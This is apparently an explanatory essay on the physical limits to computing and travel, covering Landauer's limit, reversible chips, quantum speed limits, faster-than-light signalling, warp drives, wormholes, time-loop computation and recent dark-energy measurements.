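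Engineers have begun to put reversible logic on chips. An ordinary chip charges a wire to write a 1 and drains it to write a 0, losing the energy as heat. A reversible chip moves the charge gradually and returns much of the energy to the power supply. Lloyd mentions early circuits of this kind that released much less heat than conventional ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing was making test chips that recover energy from simple arithmetic circuits, and it hoped to have a processor for AI by 2027. Today's chips release far more heat than the Landauer limit, so the first gains will come from reducing this excess.

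### Claims to have beaten the limit

Sandberg compares most claims to have erased a bit with less energy than the Landauer limit to a magic trick, in which the experimenter has used some of the energy elsewhere in the laboratory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, give the example of a machine that is supplied with blank memory and can copy any amount of data into it while releasing almost no heat. But somebody had to blank the memory first, and the Landauer limit applies again if the machine has to reuse it. Vaccaro and Barnett mention a similar case, in which a special way of measuring reduces the energy needed for erasure but increases the energy needed for measurement, so the total is no lower.

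An erasure can also be hidden in a program. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, which would apparently violate the second law. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton described a mechanical demon that works with a single molecule. It runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and neither routine seems to erase anything. Bennett replied that both routines end by returning to the same first instruction. The machine then has no record of which routine it ran, so it has erased a bit.

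Vaccaro and Barnett found a gap in the usual wording of the limit. Their memory is a particle whose spin, a kind of angular momentum, can point down for 0 or up for 1. Both directions have the same energy. The memory exchanges spin with a large reservoir of similar particles, most of which point down, in isolation from the surrounding heat. The experimenter then links more particles to the memory, one at a time, so that they all point the same way. Each addition makes it less likely that the whole group points up, until the memory is almost certainly 0. The method is the same as raising the energy of state 1, but it uses angular momentum instead of energy. If nine-tenths of the reservoir's spins point down, erasing each bit requires about 0.6ħ of angular momentum and, in the ideal case, no energy.

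This avoids the energy cost of erasure without breaking the second law, because total entropy still rises. Bennett also accepts that the entropy from an erased bit need not leave as heat. *Thermodynamics of memory erasure via a spin reservoir* (2020) suggests that the idea could lead to engines and batteries that use several conserved quantities.

Sandberg's objection still partly applies. Someone has to provide a reservoir in which most spins point down, and each erasure uses up some of that order. By the second law, restoring it with an ordinary heat reservoir would take at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. An agent would save energy only if it found such a reservoir ready-made or had spare angular momentum. Vaccaro and Barnett also acknowledge that stray magnetic fields would add to the energy required, and that a large reservoir would be difficult to build.

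### Norton's doubts about reversible computing

Norton argues that computing must dissipate more energy than Landauer and Bennett thought. *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Norton 2013) argues that the random motion of molecules makes a process balanced finely enough to be reversible about as likely to go backwards as forwards, so a driving force is needed to complete it. *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Norton 2010) estimates that even modest odds of 20 to 1 in favour of completion create at least 3k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, compared with 0.69k for erasing a bit. At 300 kelvin, this means dissipating about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than four times the Landauer limit.

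If every step had to dissipate this much energy, reversible computing would save nothing. But Bennett's drifting machines don't have to complete each step reliably. They often step backwards, and need only a slight average tendency to move forwards. In principle, such a machine could dissipate the energy needed for reliability just once, when it reached the answer. This would take a long time, so Norton's argument is a better objection to fast reversible computers than to slow ones, though nobody has shown that a large computer could work this way.

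Norton also denies that anyone has properly proved Landauer's principle. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), he argues that the successful results in this field just relabel ordinary thermodynamics. Bennett partly agrees. He calls the principle in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it helps explain why Maxwell's demon fails. The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan, in *In response to “A Hot Mess”* (2019), reply that the principle follows easily from basic physics and agrees with experiments.

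This dispute doesn't give an agent a way to erase a bit while creating less entropy. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts that erasure must create entropy if it leaves the surroundings in the same state regardless of the bit's original value.

### How energy limits speed

The Margolus-Levitin theorem sets a minimum time of πħ/(2E) for a quantum system to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

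The simplest case shows where this number comes from. A quantum state with one definite energy never changes in a way a measurement could detect, so detectable change requires a combination of energies. An equal combination of energy zero and energy 2E has an average energy of E. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from the original when one part is half a cycle ahead of the other, which takes a time of πħ/(2E). Margolus and Levitin proved that no other combination with the same average energy becomes fully distinguishable sooner.

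Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. If each logical operation moves part of the computer to a distinguishable state, a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram has an energy of 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then works more slowly.

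To reach this speed, the computer would have to use all its mass as energy for computing. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with a bit on each nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. To avoid overheating, the faster computer could make at most one error in every ten billion operations. Even then it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

Other physicists have argued that gravity imposes a lower maximum. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Rodolfo Gambini, Rafael Porto and Jorge Pullin calculate that a one-kilogram quantum computer working one step at a time could perform no more than 10⁴² operations per second.

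### Many operations, little change

Lloyd's calculation assumes that each operation takes part of the computer to a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this isn't necessary. (This is Stephen Jordan, not the Jordan who replied to Norton.)

The construction starts from a quantum computer that Richard Feynman designed with a built-in clock. The clock is a row of qubits, exactly one of which is 1. Each time the 1 hops to the next qubit, the next gate in the program acts on the data. The 1 moves along the row like a quantum particle, so it can be spread out as a wave.

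1. Take a program with G gates and add a long run of do-nothing steps before and after it.
2. Start the clock as a wave spread over roughly G places, all within the first do-nothing run. None of the real computing has happened yet.
3. Let the wave travel along the row until nearly all of it is in the final do-nothing run. It has then passed all the gates, and the data qubits hold the answer.

A wave this long has to move about its own length before it is fully distinguishable from its earlier state. Similarly, a kilometre-long train has to travel a kilometre to clear the track it was standing on, however many signals it passes. Jordan's computer goes through only about three fully distinguishable states, whether the program has a thousand gates or a billion. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still applies to those states, but it doesn't limit the number of gates.

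The gates act in a fixed order even though the timing of each is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are correlated. In one worked example, there is at least an 88 per cent chance that the computer has finished the program when someone reads the answer.

The number of operations per second for each joule of energy grows in proportion to G, so it has no upper limit. This needs a long clock, with about one extra qubit for each gate. Jordan found a way to shorten the clock, but it requires interactions among more qubits at once. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* acknowledges that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can be.

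Jordan doubts that computing speed is unlimited, and considers what else might limit it. In the basic version, a longer program runs on less energy but also more slowly. For the computer to run faster and faster on a fixed amount of energy, the interactions between qubits would have to get stronger as the program got longer. If these interactions have a maximum strength, computing speed may also have a maximum, but this is an open question. It is also unknown whether such a delicate, low-energy computer could withstand noise and imperfect parts.

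The speed of light and the density of qubits would give a more definite limit. A gate that acts on two qubits must take at least as long as light takes to travel between them. If the qubits are a tenth of a nanometre apart, about the width of an atom, that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Packing them more tightly would allow faster gates, up to whatever maximum density is possible. The holographic bound might set that maximum, but Jordan warns that the argument may not work where quantum gravity matters, because the idea of separate places may become unclear.

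Before accepting a limit as final, an agent should check whether it rules out the agent's goal or only one way of reaching it. The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem to changes between distinguishable states, but the agent may only want to run a program and get an answer. The holographic bound is harder to get round because it directly limits how much arbitrary data a region can store. If the data follow a pattern, the agent can instead store a short program that regenerates them, as a few lines of code can produce a trillion digits of pi. Most long strings of bits have no such pattern, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

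## Testing whether the speed of light can be beaten

Accelerating an object to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about six times the energy contained in its mass. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 70 times the energy in its mass, and the amount grows without limit as the object approaches light speed. People often explain the speed limit this way, as though engines will never be strong enough. On Clearer Thinking, Anders Sandberg called this a great explanation but also a "somewhat misleading" one, because it covers only things that start out slow. Photons travel at the speed of light from the moment they exist, so perhaps some other particle could start out faster.

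Tachyons are hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. A tachyon would lose energy as it sped up, so anyone could extract energy from it by making it go faster, apparently without end. Sandberg thinks a universe with tachyons would probably explode. That is a reason to doubt that they exist, regardless of how powerful an engine anyone could build.

### Why the limit comes from spacetime

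Special relativity assumes that all observers moving at constant velocity find the same laws of physics and measure the same speed for light. Both assumptions can hold only if observers in relative motion disagree about lengths and times, so speeds do not simply add. If a ship travelling at 90 per cent of light speed fires a probe forwards at 90 per cent of light speed relative to the ship, the probe's speed measured from the ground is (0.9 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 99.4 per cent of light speed. If that probe fires another in the same way, and so on, the speed measured from the ground never reaches 100 per cent.

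Observers who are moving differently can also disagree about which of two events came first, but only if light doesn't have time to get from one event to the other. A signal faster than light would connect two such events, so according to some observers it would arrive before it was sent. The limit therefore concerns cause and effect, and it applies to anything that carries a message, whatever powers it.

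The speed of light does not limit everything that seems to move. Someone who swings a powerful laser quickly enough can make its spot cross the Moon faster than light, but people on one side of the Moon can't use the spot to send a message to the other. Entangled particles give correlated results at any distance, but nobody can use them to send a message either.

Travellers can also cover more light-years than the years they age, without exceeding the speed of light, because moving clocks run slow. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, recount a calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan in which a steadily accelerating ship covers 1.2 billion light-years while its crew ages 21 years. More than a billion years would pass on Earth, and the energy required would be prohibitive.

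### A reply that arrives before the message

Sandberg described how a faster-than-light transmitter and a moving partner could send a message into the past. Suppose a space station ten light-years away is at rest relative to Earth, and an agent has built transmitters whose signals arrive instantly.

1. Earth sends a message on 1 January 2100. By Earth's reckoning, the station receives it the same day.
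2. At that moment a partner's ship is passing the station, moving away from Earth at 80 per cent of light speed. The station hands over the message.
3. The partner disagrees with Earth about what the date on Earth is "now". The difference in years is the distance in light-years times the ship's speed as a fraction of light speed, or 10 × 0.8 = 8. By the ship's reckoning, it is 1 January 2092 on Earth.
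4. The partner sends the message back with an identical transmitter, which works instantly by the ship's reckoning. Earth receives it eight years before sending it.

The message could return to Earth before it was sent even if the transmitters weren't instant. If they sent it at ten times the speed of light, the same ship would get it back 6.6 years early, and any ship moving away at more than about 20 per cent of light speed would get it back early. If they sent it at twice the speed of light, the ship would have to exceed 80 per cent. For any signal faster than light, some ship slower than light could return the message before it was sent.

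Step 4 assumes that the transmitter works the same on a moving ship as on Earth. If signals could outrun light only relative to one special state of motion, no loop would form, but the laws of physics would no longer be the same for all steadily moving observers. An agent with a faster-than-light transmitter would therefore show either that relativity's starting assumption is false or that messages can reach the past.

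### What a warp drive needs

Relativity limits how fast things can pass each other at the same place, but space itself can stretch and shrink. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble that contracts the space in front of it and expands the space behind. A ship inside would never outrun nearby light, but the bubble could carry it to a distant star sooner than light travelling outside the bubble.

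Alcubierre chose the shape of the spacetime first and then used Einstein's equations to calculate what kind of matter would produce it. This works for almost any shape if one accepts whatever matter the equations require. Alcubierre's spacetime requires negative energy, which violates the weak energy condition. *The Warp Drive* (2025) explains that this condition requires every observer to measure an energy density of zero or more. Alcubierre's spacetime also violates the null energy condition, a less demanding version that applies along the paths of light rays.

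Quantum theory allows some negative energy. Between two metal plates very close together, for example, the energy density is slightly lower than in empty space. But mathematical results called quantum inequalities restrict how much negative energy an observer can encounter and for how long. For light in flat space, making a burst of negative energy last twice as long reduces its maximum density by a factor of 16.

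According to Barzegar and colleagues, Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford applied these inequalities to a faster-than-light bubble and found that its walls could not be much thicker than the Planck length, and that it would need an implausibly large amount of negative energy. Later designs need much less, but they don't solve two other problems. A crew inside could not send a signal to the bubble's front wall, so they could not create the bubble on demand or steer it. Quantum radiation would also build up at the front wall, probably until it destroyed the bubble.

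### Recent warp drive results

Some recent warp drive designs are supposed to work without negative energy, but most of these are slower than light. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, argued that every warp drive is a shell of material coasting at some speed, so it needs propulsion like any other vehicle. They describe designs that they say require only positive energy, but these travel slower than light. The design in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024), which is built around a shell of ordinary matter, is also slower than light.

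Erik Lentz made the bolder claim that a faster-than-light drive could work with only positive energy. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) calculated what matter his design would require and found regions where its energy is negative. Barzegar and colleagues point out that physicists making such claims often mistakenly check that energy is positive for only one family of observers, when the weak energy condition covers all observers, including those moving very fast.

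In *A Warp Drive with Predominantly Positive Invariant Energy Density*, Rodal (2025) designed a warp bubble in which the flow of space has no swirl. Its peak negative energy density is about 38 times smaller than that of an Alcubierre bubble of the same size and speed, and its total positive and negative energies nearly cancel. The bubble still violates the energy conditions.

Going slower wouldn't necessarily help. Barzegar and colleagues stress that bubbles like Alcubierre's violate the energy conditions at any speed. They also argue that the shell described by Fuchs and colleagues doesn't satisfy the equation that balances pressure against gravity, and so isn't a solution of Einstein's equations. The case against warp drives may still have gaps. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) notes that the general proof that they violate the null energy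 condition needs some extra assumptions.

Even with the right matter, a bubble might not last. Most designs specify the bubble's shape at every moment, whereas real matter would evolve by itself. Barzegar and colleagues cite a simulation that specified only the starting shape, and the bubble was unstable even below light speed. *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity* (2026) also uses Alcubierre's bubble only as a starting point, and argues that the original model doesn't connect the bubble's motion to anything a pilot could control. Space Daily's *In 2026, physicists allowed an Alcubierre-shaped warp field to evolve* (2026) describes a calculation in which neighbouring paths in such a field crossed, so the field no longer had a single velocity at each point. The calculation assumed that nothing pushes on the moving matter, so some unknown force might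 stabilise the bubble.

### Why the permitted wormholes are slower

A wormhole is a tunnel joining two distant places. Light rays converge as they enter it and spread out as they leave. Ordinary matter only makes light rays converge, so keeping a wormhole open takes negative energy.

The averaged null energy condition allows negative energy in some places but requires the total along a light ray's whole path to be zero or more. Classical matter obeys this condition, so classical physics has no wormholes that anyone could cross. Quantum fields can violate it along some rays. Physicists expect quantum theory to obey a weaker version, which they have proved for flat space. It covers only the fastest rays, meaning those for which nothing slower than light could travel between any two points on the path as quickly as the ray does.

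If a wormhole were a short cut, light going through it would be taking the fastest route, so the weaker condition would apply and rule out the negative energy that the wormhole needs. The condition does not apply if the wormhole is slower than the outside route, because light going through it isn't taking the fastest route. Theory therefore permits only these slower wormholes. *The Return of the Singularities* (2020) points out that such "long" wormholes do not allow effects to come before their causes.

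Maldacena, Milekhin and Popov (2018), in *Traversable wormholes in four dimensions*, worked out an example.

1. Take two black holes with opposite magnetic charges, each with nearly the most charge its mass allows. Each has a very long throat.
2. Join the two throats. Magnetic field lines now enter one mouth, run through the wormhole, leave by the other mouth and return through the space outside, forming closed loops.
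3. Charged particles without mass can move along these loops. Confining their quantum field to a loop lowers its energy below that of empty space, much as the metal plates do for light.
4. This negative energy holds the wormhole open. If too much ordinary energy enters, the wormhole closes.

With the known particles, this works only for microscopic wormholes. In *Humanly traversable wormholes*, Maldacena and Milekhin (2020) calculated that the mouths would have to be more than about 10,000 kilometres in radius to keep gravity from tearing human travellers apart. Letting a one-tonne spaceship through would then take more than 10⁵² kinds of charged particle, but arguments like Bekenstein's suggest that there can be at most about 10³². Maldacena and Milekhin therefore turned to hypothetical matter that interacts with ordinary matter only through gravity.

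If that matter existed, a traveller could cross the galaxy in less than a second by their own clock. Tens of thousands of years would pass outside, and a light signal sent by the ordinary route would arrive first. Maldacena and Milekhin compare the trip to accelerating almost to light speed and slowing down again, except that gravity does this without the traveller having to supply the energy. An agent could use such a wormhole to travel far while barely ageing, but could not use it to get information sooner than light would bring it by the ordinary route.

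If a wormhole were a shortcut, moving one of its mouths could turn it into a time machine. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent this. Some calculations suggest that quantum fluctuations circulating through the wormhole would destroy it just before it became a time machine, but Sandberg notes that nobody has proved this rigorously.

### Measuring the speed of light and of neutrinos

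Some theories of quantum gravity predict that the speed of a photon depends slightly on its energy. The effect would be so small that astronomers need energetic photons that have travelled a very long way to look for it. On 9 October 2022, the LHAASO observatory in China recorded tens of thousands of such photons from the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen, an explosion roughly two billion light-years away.

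If a photon's speed changes in proportion to its energy, physicists can describe the strength of the effect by the energy at which the change would equal the speed of light. The LHAASO Collaboration (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, found with 95 per cent confidence that this energy is more than ten times the Planck energy (about two billion joules). Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, used the observatory's public data to set a separate lower limit of 6.2 Planck energies for photons that travel faster than normal light. A photon with a trillion electronvolts of energy could therefore be faster than ordinary light by at most about one part in 10¹⁷, which would put it about a second ahead after two billion years.

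The data are much less restrictive if the effect grows with the square of the energy, in which case the LHAASO Collaboration's limit is only 6 × 10⁻⁸ Planck energies. Neither test rules out an undiscovered signal much faster than light. But both support the assumption that no state of motion is special, and an agent could send faster-than-light messages without creating time loops only if that assumption were false.

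In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos were sent 730 kilometres through the ground from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and they seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. That would mean they were faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The difference was six times the estimated uncertainty, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The physicists did not claim to have overturned relativity, and they asked others to look for mistakes.

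There was already some evidence against the result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years earlier. They had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so the two results didn't strictly contradict each other. OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got the same answer, but it used the same timing system. In early 2012, the team found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal. Once they corrected this and a smaller clock error, the neutrinos no longer appeared to travel faster than light, and other detectors at Gran Sasso gave the same result.

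Suppose that, before the experiment, a physicist thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that neutrinos travel this fast and a 1 in 50 chance that the timing system had a hidden error of this size. Either would explain the result, so after seeing it the physicist should still consider an error 20 times as likely as faster-than-light neutrinos. Collecting more neutrinos with the same equipment wouldn't change those odds, but testing the cables or using another detector would. A more intelligent agent might have thought of the cable sooner, but would still have had to check it.

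### Computing with time loops

Many physicists take the message loop as proof that faster-than-light signals are impossible. The worry is that loops lead to contradictions, for example if someone travels back and kills their grandfather before their own parent is born. In 1991 David Deutsch showed that loops can be consistent if only the probabilities have to be the same each time round. In the grandfather example, suppose you are born with probability one half. If you are born, you go back and prevent your birth. Your birth is therefore prevented with probability one half, so the probability that you are born is still one half.

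If time loops don't lead to a contradiction, the case against them has to rely on their other consequences, such as their effect on computing. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives a simple example. Suppose an agent wants to find a password that is easy to check but hard to guess.

1. Number all the possible passwords.
2. Build a machine that takes in a number and checks the password. If it is right, the machine outputs the same number. If it is wrong, the machine outputs the next number, going back to the start after the last.
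3. Send the output back in time to be the machine's input.
4. The input and output must now be the same. This happens only if the number is that of a right password, so the machine outputs a right password after a single check.

Aaronson and Watrous proved that, under Deutsch's rule, a computer with a time loop could quickly solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the ordinary computer would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is whether White can force a win from a given position on a huge Go board within a set number of moves. A quantum computer with a time loop could do no more than an ordinary computer with one. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) shows that a computer could also solve the halting problem if there were no limit on how much data could go round the loop.

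In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson proposes treating this much power as a sign that a theory is wrong. Answers to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find them in general. Aaronson suggests assuming, as a principle of physics, that no physical process can find them quickly, much as physicists assume that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. This principle would rule out time loops. It would also require a finite maximum on the entropy of any bounded system, as the holographic bound does, because a machine that stored numbers with unlimited precision could also solve these problems quickly.

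Some evidence supports the principle. One could try to get answers quickly by leaving a computer running on Earth, flying away at nearly the speed of light and returning while still young, but reaching that speed would take an enormous amount of energy. Quantum computers seem to try every answer at once, but a measurement shows only one of them. Aaronson argues that each time a promising method fails for reasons like these, we should become more confident in the principle. Physicists have also made discoveries by taking such principles seriously, as Bekenstein did when he used the second law of thermodynamics to infer that black holes have entropy.

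An obvious objection is that physics may allow fast solutions to problems that seem hard. A physicist in 1980 could have argued that no physical machine can factor large numbers quickly, and would have wrongly ruled out quantum computers. Aaronson replies that factoring is a much more specialised problem. A fast method for NP-complete problems could find the shortest program that reproduces any set of data, which would automate much of what we call insight. But this reply is weak against someone who thinks a very intelligent agent could find physics that gives it extraordinary powers, because it rejects the method for being too powerful.

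Time loops might also exist but stay consistent in some way that avoids the hard computation. For example, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) mentions that any real computer has some chance of failing. If the computer breaks down and sends back a meaningless number that leads to the same breakdown, the history is consistent and the agent learns nothing. Time loops might then provide no extra computing power, in which case Aaronson's principle would not rule them out.

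### Two probabilities for two questions

Sandberg put the chance that the speed of light is a true limit at about 99 per cent, in answer to a question about the laws of nature. He left room for doubt because quantum uncertainty might slightly blur the boundary between what light can and can't reach, and because wormholes might provide short cuts, although he called these cheating "in some sense".

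Patel asked Adam Brown how surprising it would be if people could communicate faster than light a million years from now. Brown found this very hard to answer, since physicists have believed in the light-speed limit for only about a century and might come to see the question differently. He instead estimated the probability that the speed of light will still limit us in 100 years, first at more than 90 per cent and then at 98 per cent.

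Brown's question is partly about technology, because even if the limit is false, it will still constrain us in 100 years unless someone finds a way past it by then. Anyone who thinks the limit is 99 per cent likely to be real should therefore be at least 99 per cent confident that it will still hold in 100 years, as long as "limit" means the same thing in both questions. On that reading, Brown's 98 per cent implies slightly less confidence in the limit than Sandberg's 99 per cent. But Brown's question is about communication, so a short cut through a wormhole would count as beating the limit even if nothing inside it outran light, and Sandberg might not count that.

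Brown's 2 per cent chance of failure also shouldn't be applied afresh to every century. Doing so would leave only a 13 per cent chance that the limit still holds after 10,000 years, and almost none after a million, whereas a true law will hold however many centuries pass. If the limit is false, a more intelligent agent might find this out much sooner than we would, so Brown's 98 per cent may be too high for a century in which such an agent exists. Sandberg's estimate wouldn't need the same correction, because the laws of nature do not depend on who is looking for them.

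## Separating laws from the present state of the universe

If the universe were not expanding, a ship slower than light could eventually reach any galaxy. In our universe, most galaxies are already out of reach because the space between us and them grows faster than any ship could cross it. This limit depends on both the speed of light and dark energy, astronomers' name for whatever is speeding up the expansion. Dark energy might change even if the laws of physics don't.

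### What a cosmological constant would fix

The simplest candidate for dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that never changes. It would be about half a joule per cubic kilometre. As matter thins out, this energy comes to dominate, and the expansion approaches a steady rate at which distances double about every 12 billion years.

The expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away faster. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, calculate that this speed reaches the speed of light at a horizon about 18 billion light-years away. A signal sent today will never reach anything beyond it. In roughly 150 billion years, the expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies about 5,000-fold. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from outside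 will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so nobody could detect them.

Physicists assign this horizon an entropy of about 10¹²², using the same rule as for a black hole. *Notes on de Sitter space* (2026) puts the entropy of all the stars in the observable universe at about 10⁸¹ and that of the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies at 10¹⁰⁴. According to *Unbounded entropy in spacetimes with positive cosmological constant*, the horizon's entropy is the most that any one observer could access. Nobody knows which microscopic states this entropy counts.

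The horizon also emits radiation at a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Anything colder warms up unless an agent refrigerates it, so the Landauer limit never falls to zero. An agent also can't use this radiation as an energy source, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the body gains.

These numbers lead to a limit on all future computing. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive it roughly as follows.

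1. An agent sends self-replicating machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. They turn whatever matter they find into radiation and beam it home.
2. Radiation can get home only from the nearer half of the distance to the horizon, which is one-eighth of the volume.
3. The expansion stretches the radiation on its way back, leaving on average one-eighth of its energy.
4. The agent therefore collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.
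5. Dividing this by the Landauer limit at the horizon's temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

Computing on the spot and sending only the answers home would avoid the losses in step 3, but the distant computers would soon lose contact, and the total would be about a sixth as large. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, it would reach the limit within 600 years.

The figure of 10¹²⁰ counts erased bits. A reversible computer could carry out many logical steps for each bit it erased, so the figure is a weak guide to how much thinking an agent could do. The conclusion that the total is finite is more secure, because a computer with a finite number of states must eventually repeat earlier states.

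### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In 1979, almost two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever on a finite supply of energy.

1. Assume that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, and that a copy running at half the temperature has the same thoughts at half the speed.
2. Each thought then takes half the energy. Since there are half as many thoughts per second, the mind needs only a quarter of the power.
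3. The mind can't simply keep cooling, because its power falls with the square of the temperature, while the heat it can radiate falls with the cube. It would eventually overheat.
4. It can avoid this by hibernating for an ever larger share of the time while it continues to radiate heat.

Suppose the mind lowers its temperature by 29 per cent each time the age of the universe doubles, and cuts the share of time it is awake by the same proportion. It then has as many thoughts during each doubling as during the one before, but uses 29 per cent less energy. Its total number of thoughts grows without limit, while its total energy use never exceeds about 3.4 times what it used during the first doubling.

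This plan fails if there is a cosmological constant. The mind can't cool below the temperature of the cosmological horizon, so the energy needed per thought stops falling, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan would fail even without a cosmological constant. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while the mind is dormant and unable to repair it. The mind would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it would only ever receive a finite number of photons from them. Their most general argument is that a mind made of finite matter has finite memory, so it must erase old thoughts to have new ones, and no finite system can do this infinitely often on finite energy.

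Dyson answered that the argument fails for analogue computers, which store continuous quantities instead of separate digits. But *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that Dyson's scheme doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

### Is dark energy changing?

The best evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies. Astronomers measure how large that spacing looks at different distances to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times. They describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called *w*. For a cosmological constant, *w* is always −1.

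*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) summarises the DESI team's 2025 results. Combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the big bang, the DESI data favoured dark energy that changes over time at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, a probability of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. Adding observations of supernovae (exploding stars) gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which collection the team used.

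The highest of those figures, 4.2 sigma, fell to 3.2 after astronomers recalibrated the supernovae behind it, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*. In their own analysis, they tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regrouped DESI's galaxies and still found 3.3 to 3.4 sigma.

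*Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, September 2026) combines two of the main supernova collections into one of 2,884 likely supernovae. With DESI and other data, the combined collection favours changing dark energy at 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for extra adjustable numbers, gives only a weak preference for it.

In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what theory predicts. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) describes the 3.1 sigma result as the most robust because it doesn't depend on supernovae.

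However, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI's data alone. The signal appears when astronomers combine different kinds of measurement, so a small calibration error in any of them could distort the result. A loose cable led the OPERA experiment to report, at 6 sigma, that neutrinos travelled faster than light. Changing dark energy is a serious possibility but has not yet been established.

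In Tucker's best fit, *w* is about −0.86 today, which means dark energy loses about 4 per cent of its density each time distances grow by 10 per cent. The expansion would still be speeding up. But the fit describes the past, and the expansion over the next trillion years depends on why dark energy is changing, which nobody knows.

| What dark energy does | What happens to the limits |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | The reachable region, the horizon's entropy and future computing are all finite, and the minimum temperature is near 10⁻³⁰ kelvin |
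| Thins out slowly | The expansion keeps accelerating, so the reachable matter is still finite, but the minimum temperature falls towards zero |
| Thins out to a quarter of its density or less each time distances double | The expansion stops accelerating, and there may be no limit to how much matter eventually comes within the horizon |
| Becomes negative | The expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch" |
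| Grows denser | The horizon closes in and the minimum temperature rises, so the limits get much tighter |

Even slow thinning would remove the first objection to Dyson's plan, which needs ever lower temperatures but only a finite amount of energy. The objections about clocks and memory would remain.

If dark energy thinned out quickly, an agent could have more resources available. *A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) points out that with a cosmological constant of zero, an observer in the far future would have infinite entropy available. But Krauss and Starkman had already argued that even if there were infinite energy within the horizon, an agent might not be able to collect it all. The gravity of any collecting machine can pull in matter only from a finite region before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away, and radiation thins out too fast to make up the difference.

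David Deutsch has discussed some models of a collapsing universe in which memory, energy and the number of computing steps are all unlimited, even though time runs out. Schilling describes a Big Crunch as only a remote possibility.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Even if the total is finite, an agent might get more computing from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) used this idea to suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a season that is too warm.

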